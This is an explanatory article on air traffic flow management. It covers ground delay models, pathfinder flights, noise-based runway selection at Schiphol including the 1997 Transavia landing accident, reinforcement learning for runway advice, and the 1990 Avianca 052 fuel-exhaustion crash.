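Researchers have turned this choice into an optimisation problem with many time periods and many possible weather outcomes. Hoang and colleagues credit Richetta and Odoni with the foundational version for a single airport, in which the planner fixes all the ground delays at the start. A compact form counts flights instead of tracking each one:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_t G_t + k\sum_q p_q \sum_t W_{t,q}$$

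subject to

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + D_t - A_t,$$

$$W_{t,q} \ge W_{t-1,q} + A_t - C_{t,q},$$

$$A_t,\ G_t,\ W_{t,q} \ge 0.$$

$D_t$ is the number of flights due to arrive in period $t$, and $A_t$ is the number that the planner allows to arrive. The difference is added to $G_t$, the queue on the ground. Each weather scenario $q$ has a probability $p_q$ and a landing capacity $C_{t,q}$. If more flights arrive than this capacity allows, the surplus is added to $W_{t,q}$, the queue in the air. The planner must choose a single set of arrivals $A_t$ for all scenarios before knowing which one will occur.

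Holding one extra flight for one period adds a certain penalty of 1, while releasing it adds a penalty of $k$ only if there turns out to be no room. The planner should therefore hold the flight when $k$ times the chance of a shortage exceeds 1. With $k=5$, that means a chance above 20%. The full model makes this comparison for every period at once, including the effect of one period's queue on the next.

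A static model of this kind doesn't account for what managers learn as the morning goes on. In 2007, Avijit Mukherjee and Mark Hansen published a dynamic model that does. It can give a flight different departure times in different scenarios, but only if managers can tell the scenarios apart by the earlier departure time. Suppose early and late clearing look identical until 08:30. A flight that leaves at 08:00 in one scenario must also leave at 08:00 in the other, while a flight due out at 09:00 can leave on time if the fog is lifting and wait if it isn't.

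Other researchers have extended ground-holding models to several airports, and to networks with limited airspace and a choice of routes. But according to Hoang and colleagues, commercial systems around the world still use a much simpler procedure in which people select the flights and set a rate, and the software queues the flights. They argue that replacing it would require expensive retraining and recertification, and would discard decades of unwritten expertise. This argument favours their own program, which is designed to fit the existing procedure, but it is plausible. The models also require probabilities and capacities for every scenario, which a manager with a weather forecast may not have.

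### Revising a programme and ending it early

The Command Center deals with uncertainty mainly by adjusting programmes already in operation. Under the 2014 order, staff monitor each programme and revise, compress or cancel it as conditions change. They can also give priority to flights recovering from a diversion. Before cancelling a programme, the Command Center must hold a conference with the affected facilities and airlines and agree how to release the waiting traffic.

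When fog clears early, short flights benefit much more than long ones. Suppose two flights are due to land at 10:00, one from an hour away and the other from five hours away, and one of them must take an hour's delay. At 08:30 it becomes clear that the fog will lift before 10:00. If the short flight was assigned the delay, managers can cancel the delay and let the flight leave at 09:00 as planned. If the long flight was assigned it, that flight left at 06:00 instead of 05:00 and has already lost the hour.

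*Ration-by-distance* is an allocation method that gives long flights priority and puts the delay on short ones, which managers can release quickly if the weather improves. *Ground Delay Program Planning Under Uncertainty Based on the Ration-by-Distance Principle* proves that this minimises total expected delay, under certain assumptions about how managers revise programmes. It also finds that the extreme version is unfair, and proposes a constrained version as a practical alternative. Without constraints, an airline that flies mostly short routes into a foggy airport would repeatedly absorb much of the delay, to the benefit of airlines flying longer routes.

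Exempting distant airports is a cruder way to trade fairness for flexibility. The manager who sets the boundary decides how much fairness to give up.

Revising a programme also lets managers avoid some of the unnecessary delay a cautious plan can cause. In the fog example, if managers notice an early clearing soon enough to save 600 of the 1,500 ground minutes, the cautious plan wastes only 900. It then becomes the better choice once the chance of late clearing exceeds 23%, instead of 33%. Managers who can react quickly can therefore justify holding more flights at the start.

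A better forecast would also help, which is part of the appeal of AI congestion predictions such as those in the FAA's SMART system. In the original example, either plan has an expected cost of 1,000 when the chance of late clearing is one third. A perfect forecast would reduce that to zero, so it would be worth 1,000.

### Pathfinder flights

Flights leaving a busy airport pass through departure fixes, which are set points on the way out of the local airspace. Controllers close a fix when thunderstorms block it. Radar and short-term forecasts may not show whether the route has become usable again, so controllers sometimes ask one flight, called a pathfinder, to try it. If it gets through, they can reopen the fix and release the waiting flights.

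*Collaborative Decision-Making and Optimal Utilization of Pathfinding Flights during Convective Weather* (Choi, Idris and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from New York. On 31 July 2024, Delta Air Lines Flight 569 set out to test a closed fix called LANNA. Storms were still in the way, so the flight had to divert towards another fix, PARKE, and LANNA stayed closed.

Traffic managers or an airline's dispatchers, who plan and monitor its flights, can propose a pathfinder, but the crew may refuse. Managers can therefore keep a fix closed on their own authority, but they need a willing crew to test it. NBAA describes a similar right for ordinary reroutes: operators may turn down a specific route and choose an alternative such as a ground delay, and pilots must tell the controller if they cannot fly the route for safety or fuel reasons.

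The procedures are still developing. In autumn 2024, a working group of FAA and airline staff recommended looking at tools for deciding when to reopen a route, and at how the two sides request and volunteer pathfinders. By the following spring, FAA (2025) reported that team members had tried a communication tool in monthly exercises based on past storms. They had done no further work on evaluating weather forecasts, and acknowledged in their slides that they had "dropped the ball on this item".

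#### Modelling the decision

Choi and colleagues interviewed FAA traffic managers, dispatchers and pilots, then built a model with four states: the fix is closed, managers are looking for a pathfinder, the pathfinder is flying, or the fix is open. In each period, the weather is good enough to start looking with probability $g$, a flight accepts with probability $a$, and the attempt succeeds with probability $s$. A failed attempt returns the fix to the closed state. An open fix stays open with probability $g$. Solving their equations gives the long-run share of time that the fix is open:

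$$\pi_{\text{open}} = \frac{sg/(1-g)}{1 + g + g/a + sg/(1-g)}.$$

With invented values of $g=0.8$ and $s=0.9$, the fix is open 51% of the time if half of all offers produce a volunteer, but only 27% of the time if one in ten does. When the airport is already close to its limit, a drop that large can make the departure queue grow very quickly.

Some of this effect comes from how the model works. A closed fix can reopen only after a flight agrees to test it, so managers can't reopen it even when the storm has plainly moved away. Worsening weather also can't interrupt the search for a volunteer. In reality, a lack of volunteers would probably matter less on days when the radar picture was clear.

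The paper then considers each flight's reasons for accepting. The flight gains a reward $T$ for leaving sooner and pays a cost $c$ for the extra work. It also risks a further cost $d$, for fuel and turbulence, if the attempt fails. Its net benefit and chance of accepting are

$$U = T - c - (1-s)d, \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta U}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ makes the decision depend more strongly on the benefit. A flight with nothing to gain or lose is equally likely to accept or refuse.

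In the worst case, every flight refuses. Choi and colleagues consider ten candidate flights, each either reluctant, with an 88% chance of refusing, or willing, with a 12% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse stays below 10% as long as no more than 88.6% of flights are reluctant. Even if all ten are reluctant, it is only about 28%.

This is reassuring only if crews decide independently. Crews in the same queue see the same storm and may hear about each other's refusals, so one refusal could easily lead to another. When the researchers add a shared source of uncertainty, it usually makes a complete refusal more likely.

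#### Who to ask first

The order of the offers matters because the first flight to accept ends the search. Choi and colleagues simulated this with about 30 evening departures from New York's JFK airport on 23 September 2025, including 14 eastbound flights that could serve as pathfinders. For each candidate and each place in the order, they ran the simulation with and without a pathfinder, keeping the random events the same so that any difference came from the pathfinder. They then searched for the best order under two objectives.

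To cut total delay without disrupting the queue, traffic managers should make their first offers to flights already near the front. Dispatchers who want to help their own airline should favour flights further back, because those gain most from jumping the queue. Most of the benefit came from the first few offers under either objective. The program found an order in 14 seconds on average for traffic managers and 20 seconds for dispatchers, and always in under four minutes, so it could be fast enough to use during a storm.

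The dispatchers' results are a little artificial because the simulation let one dispatcher choose among all 14 flights, of which Delta, for example, had only three. A larger problem is that the researchers lacked reliable data on the costs to the flight, so they set both $c$ and $d$ to zero. Every simulated flight was therefore at least as likely to accept as to refuse, however much fuel or turbulence a failed attempt might involve.

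## Choosing runways for noise at Amsterdam Schiphol

The scheduling formula includes noise as well as delay, and at Amsterdam Schiphol noise often decides which runways aircraft use. The airport lies nine kilometres south-west of the city and has six runways pointing in four main directions, so the choice of runway largely determines whose homes the aircraft fly over. It also affects how many flights the airport can handle, how much fuel they burn and how much crosswind their crews face.

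### The ranked list

LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, selects runways in combinations. Outside peak hours, aircraft land on one runway and take off from another. Controllers may add a second landing runway in an arrival peak, or a second departure runway in a departure peak.

The preferential sequence ranks the runway combinations. The airport authority draws it up with LVNL, following an order of preference that the government has agreed, according to LVNL's *Current runway usage at Schiphol*. The ranking can change as noise around the airport builds up. Schiphol's *Noise and runway combinations* names the Kaagbaan as the preferred runway for landings and the Polderbaan for take-offs, because their flight paths cross less densely populated areas. The Polderbaan's take-off end is over four kilometres from the control tower, so using it to reduce noise means a long taxi.

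Controllers go down the list to the first combination that satisfies the constraints. For crosswind, the rule looks like this:

$$\text{choose the highest-ranked } c \text{ such that } V\,|\sin(\theta-h_r)| \le L \text{ for every runway } r \text{ in } c.$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed, $\theta$ the direction it blows from, $h_r$ the runway's heading and $L$ the crosswind limit. Tailwind and visibility add further conditions. LVNL's *How does runway use work at Schiphol?* explains that in fog, controllers can't use certain combinations whose runways are in line with each other.

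The airport's entry in the official handbook for pilots, LVNL's *EHAM AD 2.1 AERODROME LOCATION INDICATOR AND NAME*, sets out who may depart from the list. Controllers may do so if:

- the landing aids on the selected runway don't suit the weather;
- no combination meets the crosswind limits;
- the runways are too slippery;
- there are heavy showers or reports of wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) near the airport.

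A pilot who considers the landing runway unsafe can ask for another, but wanting a shorter taxi route is not an accepted reason. Controllers will grant the request if traffic and other conditions permit, and the pilot must then submit a written report.

### Three combinations and three weights

A ranked list hides a trade-off that a weighted score makes visible. Suppose an airport has three combinations for the next hour. (These numbers are invented and don't describe Schiphol's actual combinations.)

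| Combination | Total delay (minutes) | Extra fuel (tonnes) | People exposed to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 300 | 12 | 4,000 |
| Middle | 200 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Fast | 120 | 6 | 20,000 |

Count each minute of delay as one point and each tonne of fuel as ten. Let $n$ be the number of points for every thousand people exposed. The scores, where lower is better, are

$$\text{quiet: } 420+4n,\qquad \text{middle: } 280+10n,\qquad \text{fast: } 180+20n.$$

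| Noise weight $n$ | Quiet | Middle | Fast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 440 | 330 | 280 | Fast |
| 15 | 480 | 430 | 480 | Middle |
| 30 | 540 | 580 | 780 | Quiet |

The fast combination ranks first when the noise weight is below 10, and the quiet one when it is above about 23. But at a noise weight of 30, raising the fuel weight from 10 points to 25 puts the middle combination narrowly ahead, with 700 points to the quiet one's 720 (lower is better).

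Planners choose how to measure noise as well as how much weight to give it. If they count the people exposed, someone who hears one aircraft counts the same as someone who hears 40. This measure also favours sending nearly all aircraft over the same 4,000 people every day. A planner who thinks that unfair has to add a term for repeated exposure or rotate the runways.

The people who write a ranked list settle these questions in advance. Controllers don't have to decide during a storm how much residents' sleep matters, but they can't see from the ranking how close the second choice came to the first.

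### A crosswind just inside the limit

Suppose the crosswind limit is 20 knots. The wind averages 25 knots from 50 degrees off the runway's heading, with gusts to 34. The average crosswind is $25\sin 50° \approx 19$ knots, which is within the limit, but the crosswind reaches 26 knots in the gusts.

LVNL's wind criteria disregard gusts below 10 knots, which presumably means gusts less than 10 knots above the average wind. The gusts here are nine knots above it, so the runway still passes. If they reached 35 knots instead of 34, they would count, and the runway would be about seven knots over the limit, although the landing would be hardly any harder.

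A controller might reasonably want to change runways before that happens, for example if two crews have just abandoned their landings or the wind is shifting. A further shift of ten degrees would raise even the average crosswind to nearly 22 knots. A change also takes time to arrange, about 20 minutes according to the Dutch transport ministry in 1998. At 30 landings an hour, another ten aircraft would land on the old runway in that time.

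None of the listed grounds plainly covers an early runway change when the wind is still within the limit and no one has reported wind shear. The controller would have to rely on the system's first principle, that traffic safety prevails at all times, which is broad enough to justify the change. But a controller who switched every time the wind came near the limit would send many more flights over neighbourhoods that the runway preference list was meant to spare.

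### The Transavia landing of December 1997

At about 23:50 on 24 December 1997, a Boeing 757 of the Dutch airline Transavia landed at Schiphol in a strong south-westerly wind. Its nose wheel broke off, and it came to rest in the grass near the end of the runway. Controllers were using the Zwanenburgbaan (then runway 19R, now 18C) for landings.

Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Ongeval Transavia-toestel* (1998), a letter from the transport minister to parliament, states that the noise system had allowed crosswinds of up to 15 knots by day and 25 by night since 1990. The night limit was higher because lighter traffic let controllers line aircraft up with the runway further out. These limits marked the point at which controllers should move to a different runway preference, not the most an aircraft could handle. Manufacturers had demonstrated landings in crosswinds of 30 knots or more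 with most modern jets.

The table shows the crosswind on three runways for the different wind readings from that night. The crosswinds are calculated from the runways' present headings and could be out by a knot or two.

| Wind reading | Zwanenburgbaan (used) | Kaagbaan, from the north-east | Buitenveldertbaan, from the east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower's last report, average: 240°, 30 knots | 25 | 1 | 14 |
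| Tower's last report, gusts: 240°, 43 knots | 36 | 2 | 19 |
| Pilot's instruments at about 600 feet: 240°, 50 knots | 42 | 2 | 23 |
| Flight computers at landing: 265°, about 60 knots | 59 | 27 | 2 |

The tower's average wind put the Zwanenburgbaan right at the night limit, and the gusts were far beyond it. In a debate recorded in *Ongeval Transavia-toestel* (2001), from the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of the Dutch parliament), transport minister Tineke Netelenbos told MPs that the crew had the last wind report a few minutes before landing but didn't work out the crosswind from it. They also kept the autopilot on until just before touchdown, which left the pilot little time to steady the aircraft by hand. The nose wheel hit the runway so hard that it broke. The crew could no longer steer, and the wind pushed the aircraft off the side of the runway.

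#### Was the noise system to blame?

The Dutch transport safety board published its investigation in December 1999. According to Siem Buijs, a Christian Democrat MP in the debate, it identified excessive crosswind as the most important factor. By his account, it also found that aircraft could not land on runway 24 (the Kaagbaan approached from the north-east), which pointed almost straight into the wind, because noise rules barred the approach over Amsterdam.

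Labour's Rob van Gijzel thought the argument about runways was a distraction. He said the crew had known about the weather since departure and should have broken off the landing or diverted to Brussels or Rotterdam. He also claimed that the Buitenveldertbaan would have had an equally bad crosswind from the other side. But the wind he cited, 50 knots from 240 degrees, would give a crosswind of about 23 knots there and 42 on the Zwanenburgbaan.

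Netelenbos said that the Buitenveldertbaan would have been safer. She relied on a later study by the Dutch aerospace laboratory and Boeing, which used data from the aircraft's computers. According to the study, the wind was blowing from 265 degrees at about 60 knots, nearly straight down that runway. Yet she also told MPs that the 50-knot wind had produced a crosswind of only 32 knots, within Transavia's and Boeing's limits. The 32-knot figure is hard to reconcile with either the pilot's reading or the new study. It is close to the crosswind that would result from the gusts of 45 knots from 230 degrees given in the airport's recorded weather broadcast.

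Van Gijzel raised a better objection when he asked whether it was wise, in a storm of 50 or 60 knots, to choose an approach over the most densely populated area. A noise ranking that keeps aircraft away from houses also makes a crash into them less likely. Opening the Buitenveldertbaan would have reduced the risk to passengers but exposed more residents to a smaller risk. The minister promised to deal with risks on the ground in new aviation legislation and a model of accident causes, so the debate didn't settle how to weigh the risk to passengers against the risk to residents.

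### What changed after the accident

The government replaced the two crosswind limits with a single limit of 20 knots, day and night, on the advice of a committee with members from the aviation industry. The new limit would have ruled out the Zwanenburgbaan that Christmas Eve on the tower's average wind alone. But it also raised the daytime limit by five knots. One MP pointed out that ICAO's figure was 15 knots, and Netelenbos replied that many American airports used 20.

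Only three years earlier, Dutch airlines and the airport had wanted 25 knots by day as well, so that they could use the noisiest runways less, but the ministry had refused, mainly on safety grounds. It argued that with a limit closer to what aircraft can handle, more crews would need an exception, and in heavy traffic each exception would disrupt the flow and cause delay. Crews might then hesitate to ask for another runway or abandon a landing. On this reasoning, the limit should be low enough that pilots seldom have to overrule the system. The 20-knot limit traded some of that safety margin by day for a larger one at night.

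Other replies dealt with information and authority:

- The tower got better wind displays, and controllers had to warn pilots of certain risks. The minister did not adopt the board's recommendation that controllers calculate crosswind and tailwind for crews, because she wanted international agreement first.
- Transavia changed its instructions so that a crew in the same situation would have to break off the landing.
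- The minister said that controllers could open any runway if flight safety required it. She called it a misunderstanding that they would never assign the Buitenveldertbaan, but the pilot had to ask for it.
- A pilot who could show that safety required a different runway would face no penalty. The ministry was also looking for a way to keep such landings out of the airport's noise totals.

The last item matters because the airport would have a reason to discourage these requests if the landings used up part of the noise allowance. Netelenbos said controllers must always grant a request made for safety. LVNL now promises to grant one "when possible". This is a weaker guarantee but a more realistic one, since another aircraft may be on the runway.

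### Eighteen changes a day

In April 2017, the Dutch Safety Board, the transport board's successor, published a wider investigation of Schiphol after several incidents, including near-collisions. DutchNews (2017) reports that the Board found no evidence that the airport was unsafe at the time, but warned that air traffic control was approaching its safe limits. The Board was concerned, among other things, that Schiphol changed its runway combination 18 times a day to limit noise, and recommended fewer changes.

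If nearly all of those changes fall between 06:00 and 23:00, they come about once an hour. At the ministry's old lead time of 20 minutes per change, controllers would spend six hours a day preparing for or making changes. For each change, they have to redirect arriving aircraft and alter taxi routes while keeping existing traffic moving.

Scoring each hour separately does not account for changes between runway combinations. Suppose the middle combination is best at 09:00 and 11:00, but the fast one is 30 points better at 10:00. An hourly optimiser would switch to the fast combination at 10:00 and back at 11:00. If each change carries a penalty of more than 15 points, keeping the middle combination throughout is better. The Board's recommendation implies that this penalty had been too low. Following it would mean more noise for some residents or more delay for some passengers.

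The Board also criticised how the airport made decisions. Flight Safety Foundation's *Study Pinpoints Risks at Amsterdam’s Schiphol* (2017) quotes the Board's finding that no single criterion existed for the overall safety of air traffic around the airport. Noise did have a ranked list, and an organisation can easily neglect what it doesn't measure. NL Times' *Schiphol's explosive growth puts safety at risk* (2017) reports that the Board also saw signs of a structural lack of capacity in air traffic control. That would leave controllers with less attention for noticing when a permitted runway had become a poor choice.

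In its reply, Schiphol (2017) welcomed the report, described itself as a safe airport and promised to follow up the recommendations. A year later, the Board complained that the minister and the airport had used its report to stress how safe Schiphol was, while passing over its warning about the limits (DutchNews, *Schiphol expansion should focus on safety not numbers, says Dutch safety board*, 2018). Dutch pilots raised the same problem in a letter to parliament. They counted about 16 changes a day, which they said confused both crews and controllers (NL Times, *Poor safety measures at Schiphol Airport say pilots*).

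The airport and its partners later commissioned a risk analysis of the changes. It confirmed that the changes created risk but rated most of it acceptable, and recommended reducing only the complexity and workload. An outside reviewer wanted the analysis to take future growth into account more. The Board and the analysis differ partly over what to measure. Each change may be acceptable on its own, but the Board was worried about how many changes controllers had to handle in a day in addition to their other work.

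### The noise rules in 2026

Besides the ranked list, Schiphol has noise rules that limit which runways can be used. Under the rules in force in June 2026, LVNL closes several runways to landings between 22:30 and 06:30 local time, including the Buitenveldertbaan, the Kaagbaan from the north-east and the Zwanenburgbaan from the north. Controllers must make exceptions for emergencies and when no other runway is usable.

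These closures would matter on a night like that of the Transavia accident. With the wind at 240 degrees and 30 knots, the Polderbaan, approached from the north, would be the only open runway where aircraft could land without a tailwind. It runs parallel to the Zwanenburgbaan, so the crosswind would again be about 25 knots. If the 20-knot limit still applies, the exception takes effect and controllers can open the Kaagbaan or the Buitenveldertbaan. If the average crosswind were 19 knots, those runways would stay closed unless a pilot asked for another runway or the controller relied on the general safety principle.

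Other rules exclude noisy aircraft whatever runway they would use. Regulators measure an aircraft's noise at three points and compare each result with a limit in ICAO's Chapter 3 standard. The aircraft's margin is the total number of decibels by which it falls below the three limits. Schiphol bars aircraft with a margin below 13 from taking off or landing between 23:00 and 07:00. Those with a margin below 10 may not use the airport by day either, unless they already had permission before November 2023. Aircraft that meet only the older Chapter 2 standard may not use the airport at all.

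The airport also limits how many flights airlines can schedule. Schiphol's *AMS Capacity Declaration Winter 2026* (2026) sets limits on arrivals and departures for every 20-minute interval and every rolling hour, based on the runways expected to be in use. Each arrival or departure peak must last at least 40 minutes, except the first of the morning, which can last 20. Without this minimum, controllers might have to change the runway combination every few minutes to fit the timetable. They may still have to change it when the weather changes.

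### Learning runway choices from past decisions

Researchers are also developing programs that advise on runway combinations. An updated version of *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) cites two papers by NASA researchers. The first, *Airport Runway Configuration Management with Offline Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2023, and a 2024 sequel added forecasts.

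In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. For runways, the situation $s$ could include the wind, the visibility, the expected traffic and the combination in use. The action $a$ is the next combination, and the reward $r$ could be a negative score for delay, fuel and noise. The program estimates the value of each action from

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right],$$

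where $s'$ is the situation that follows and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A program usually learns these values by trial and error, which an airport could not allow with real aircraft. "Offline" means the program learns instead from records of what controllers chose and what happened next. "Model-free" means it estimates the values directly, without first building a model of how the airport behaves.

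The records contain little information about choices that controllers rarely made, so the estimate for such a choice can be far too high by accident, and the $\max$ in the formula then selects it. A common remedy is to lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. This makes the advice safer in ordinary conditions but also keeps it close to past practice. A program trained this way on Schiphol's records would have many examples of the Polderbaan and Kaagbaan in use, but very few of the Buitenveldertbaan in use during a night-time storm. It could learn the noise preference from those records even if its reward counted only delay.

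This also makes success hard to measure. A program that agrees with controllers 95% of the time may only be imitating them, and the remaining 5% could include most of the storms. When the program and the controllers disagree, the records contain only the outcome of the controllers' choice, so testing the program's alternative requires a simulation or a careful statistical estimate.

Forecasts are a sensible addition because changing runways takes time, and a program that reacts only to the present wind will recommend a new runway about 20 minutes late. In December 1997, a useful forecast would have had to predict the wind's direction as well as its strength, because the Kaagbaan had almost no crosswind when the wind was from 240 degrees, and the Buitenveldertbaan had almost none when it was from 265 degrees.

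## Avianca Flight 052, 1990: an emergency that was never declared

On the evening of 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 052, a Colombian Boeing 707 flying from Bogotá to New York by way of Medellín, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The flight had spent 77 minutes in holding patterns because Kennedy airport could not land all the aircraft heading for it, even though a ground delay programme was in force. The crew never told controllers that they had an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

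### How 33 landings an hour became the plan

The FAA's Central Flow Control Facility in Washington, which did the job the Command Center does now, had ten programmes running that day. Early that morning, a flow specialist at New York approach control asked for about 28 landings an hour at Kennedy. The central supervisor wondered whether 30 to 32 would be possible. The specialist looked up the standard rate for the expected runway and weather and told him it was 26, but the supervisor then set the programme at 33 landings an hour.

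He expected some flights to cancel, so he thought that entering a rate of 33 arrivals an hour would produce about 28, much as an airline overbooks a flight. He also feared that a lower rate would push ground delays up to three hours, which he considered unacceptable. He called New York for approval but reached a different specialist, who told him to "go with it". The person who entered the rate in Washington did not know about the overbooking. He thought Kennedy could land 33 an hour on two parallel runways, and he passed that on to the colleague who relieved him.

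Investigators later obtained the standards, which gave 24 landings an hour for the planned runway and 23 for runway 22 left, where Avianca 052 tried to land.

New York approach control objected again in a telephone conference at 11:00. Its specialist called 33 arrivals an hour "really unrealistic" and thought 25 achievable if everything went well. Boston's en route centre expected to send 55 arrivals in two and a half hours, or 22 an hour, so a rate of 25 would leave room for only three an hour from everywhere else. Many of Boston's flights came from overseas, and the programme couldn't hold overseas flights, including Avianca 052, at their departure airports.

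A simple queue shows how much the rate mattered. If $a$ aircraft arrive each hour and $c$ land, then after $t$ hours the queue and the wait for a new arrival are

$$Q=(a-c)\,t, \qquad W=\frac{Q}{c}.$$

If 33 aircraft arrive and 25 land each hour, the queue after four hours is 32 aircraft and the wait is 77 minutes. If 28 land each hour, the queue is 20 aircraft and the wait is 43 minutes. The 77-minute result matches Avianca's holding time only by coincidence, because the real queue grew and shrank as the weather changed and flights diverted.

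### Ground stops that came too late

Forecasters expected Kennedy to keep two landing runways until 20:00. By 15:47, fog had closed runway 22 right to landings, and three or four crews had broken off their approaches to 22 left and climbed away. Avianca 052 had left Medellín 39 minutes earlier.

A missed approach uses up a landing slot and puts the aircraft back in the queue. That evening, Kennedy's tower estimated that a fifth of the approaches in the previous hour had been missed. At that rate, a runway that can take 23 approaches an hour lands only about 18 aircraft.

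At 16:01, the central facility asked New York's en route centre whether it wanted a ground stop, and the centre replied "not yet". About 38 flights from the New York and Washington regions were still on the ground, and more than 100 nationwide. The facility stopped departures from several Midwestern regions at 16:23 but released them at 17:05, while its traffic display was out of order. A minute later, New York approach control logged more holding at CAMRN, a point 39 nautical miles south of Kennedy. Washington's centre stopped its own departures for about an hour in the early evening. The next wide stop came at 20:59, when only about five flights bound for Kennedy were still on the ground.

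The NTSB concluded that the central facility had acted too late and then stopped too few regions for too short a time. The NTSB was right that a stop at 16:00 would not have cleared the queue already in the air, but the queue was growing by eight aircraft an hour and would have grown much more slowly without those 38 nearby flights. Flow managers told investigators they would have chosen a lower rate if weather staff had warned them about the strong winds, which were making it hard for controllers to space aircraft.

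### Three holds and the fuel that was left

The aircraft took off with enough fuel for the planned flight of four hours and 40 minutes to Kennedy, a diversion to Boston and the required reserves. It stayed in the air for six hours and 26 minutes.

| Time | Event | Fuel left (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:08 | Leaves Medellín | about 80,500 |
| 18:39 | Cruising north | 29,300 |
| 19:04–19:23 | First hold, over Norfolk, Virginia (19 minutes) | about 21,000 at the end |
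| 19:42 | Starts its descent | 17,000 |
| 19:43–20:12 | Second hold, near Atlantic City (29 minutes) | about 12,400 at the end |
| 20:18–20:47 | Third hold, at CAMRN (29 minutes) | about 7,000 at the end |
| 21:23 | Missed approach at Kennedy | about 1,500 |
| 21:32 | Engines begin to fail | almost none |

The flight engineer logged the fuel figures for 18:39 and 19:42. The later figures are estimates that assume a steady burn rate until the engines failed. That rate is close to the holding consumption the NTSB calculated.

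The flight plan allowed 7,600 pounds of fuel to fly from Kennedy to Boston and 4,800 for half an hour of holding, or 12,400 in total. By these estimates, the crew had only that much left after the second hold, before they reached New York. Forecasts available before departure had also put Boston's weather below the legal minimum for an alternate, and by 20:50 visibility there was an eighth of a mile. While the flight circled near Atlantic City, visibility was five miles at Philadelphia and seven at Baltimore.

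Pan American's crews talked to their dispatchers throughout the evening, and the dispatchers gave them the latest weather and agreed on a time for each flight to divert. Investigators found no record that the Avianca crew contacted a dispatcher.

For the third hold, controllers told the crew to expect further clearance at 20:30, then at 20:39, and then at 21:05. These times are only estimates, given mainly so that a crew knows when to start the approach if the radio fails. The NTSB thought the crew might have taken the first two as firm.

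### What the crew said and what controllers heard

After the crew received a third estimate of when they could leave the hold, the first officer, who handled the radio, told the New York centre, "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long the flight could hold and what its alternate was. The first officer answered that they could hold for about five minutes. He said the alternate had been Boston, "but we can't do it now", because they would run out of fuel.

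A second controller was listening so that he could arrange the handover. He was already telephoning approach control by the time the first officer explained about Boston, and he told them only that Avianca could hold for five more minutes. Approach control accepted the flight within seconds. The centre's controllers had understood that the crew would need to leave for Boston in five minutes, so they believed they had dealt with the request. Approach control didn't know about the request and treated the flight as routine traffic. At 20:54 it sent the aircraft round in a full circle to make room for others.

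The crew believed the opposite. At 21:09, as they descended, the flight engineer told his colleagues in Spanish that controllers were giving them priority.

On the approach, the headwind fell from about 60 knots at 1,000 feet to 20 knots at the ground. The aircraft sank far below the correct path. At 200 feet the captain still couldn't see the runway, so he climbed away. He told the first officer to "tell them we are in emergency". The first officer read back the tower's heading and added that they would try again and were "running out of fuel". The tower controller replied "okay" and did not pass the remark on. The captain, whose English was limited, asked twice whether the first officer had told them, and the first officer said yes both times.

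The first officer repeated to approach control that they were running out of fuel. At 21:26, the controller proposed to take the flight 15 miles north-east before turning it back, and asked whether the crew had enough fuel for that. The first officer thanked him and said, "I guess so". Six minutes later the engines began to fail. The first officer reported that two engines had failed and again asked for "priority". At about 21:34 the aircraft hit a hillside in the village of Cove Neck, about 16 miles from the airport.

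### The authority that nobody used

The captain never used his emergency authority to depart from the rules. If he had declared an emergency at CAMRN, he could have flown straight to the final approach, and controllers would have had to move other aircraft out of the way.

Controllers could also have started emergency handling themselves. The FAA's order required them to give maximum assistance once a pilot declared an emergency or they decided that one existed, and then to tell the other units concerned. They also had a duty to clarify confusing messages that might affect safety.

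The word "priority" did not trigger any of this. The FAA's handbook defined it as precedence by order of urgency or importance, but did not require controllers to take any specific action in response. Controllers told investigators that they would respond immediately to "mayday", "pan-pan" (the call for an urgent problem short of distress) or "emergency", and would do their best for a pilot who asked for "priority".

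The crew had some reason to expect special treatment when they asked for priority. Boeing's bulletins advised pilots with very little fuel to request "priority handling", and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had left Boeing's training believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. Controllers sometimes did treat priority as a special status. That same afternoon, a controller at New York's centre asked whether a pilot with a sick passenger was "declaring a priority handling" before giving him special treatment.

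The two words also have different effects after the controller's first reply. A crew requesting priority is asking for a better place in the queue, so a controller can grant it and regard the matter as closed, as New York's centre did when it released the flight from the hold. A declared emergency describes the state of the aircraft, and each controller has to pass it to the next until the flight lands.

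Controllers have good reasons to rely on a formal declaration. They can't see an aircraft's fuel gauges, and on a night with dozens of flights waiting, the most insistent crew might otherwise land first. But relying on a declaration makes the override depend on one person's choice of words. The crew of Flight 052 knew how much fuel they had but never declared an emergency, so the controllers saw no need to use their power to reorder the queue.

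A pilot may also avoid the word "emergency" on purpose. Investigators asked whether pilots say "priority" instead because they fear a penalty or the written report that follows an emergency. FAA officials confirmed they required a report but said they would take no unwarranted action. Nobody could establish whether the Avianca crew had these fears.

### Where the Board and its critics placed the blame

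The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to communicate an emergency before the fuel ran out. It listed three contributing factors: the crew's failure to use a dispatcher, the FAA's inadequate flow management, and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel. It also blamed wind shear, fatigue and stress for the failed approach.

The Board considered the controllers' handling proper given what they had heard, though it was concerned that they attached no significance to the word "priority". It criticised the flow programme for allowing too little for overseas arrivals and missed approaches, but declined to link those failures directly to the cause because the crew had had several chances to prevent the accident. This is reasonable as a judgement about the crew, but flow management still matters because an overloaded queue makes more crews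 depend on getting an emergency call exactly right.

Two of the five Board members filed separate statements. Jim Burnett accepted the probable cause but voted against the report because he thought it was too lenient on air traffic control. He pointed out that the tower had not given the crew the latest wind-shear report or passed on their remark about fuel. He suspected that controllers' workload was largely to blame, along with flow managers who had "intentionally allowed" more traffic than the system could handle. Christopher Hart rejected the finding about terminology. He argued that "Mayday" and "emergency" were already standard and clear, and that the pilots had failed to use them.

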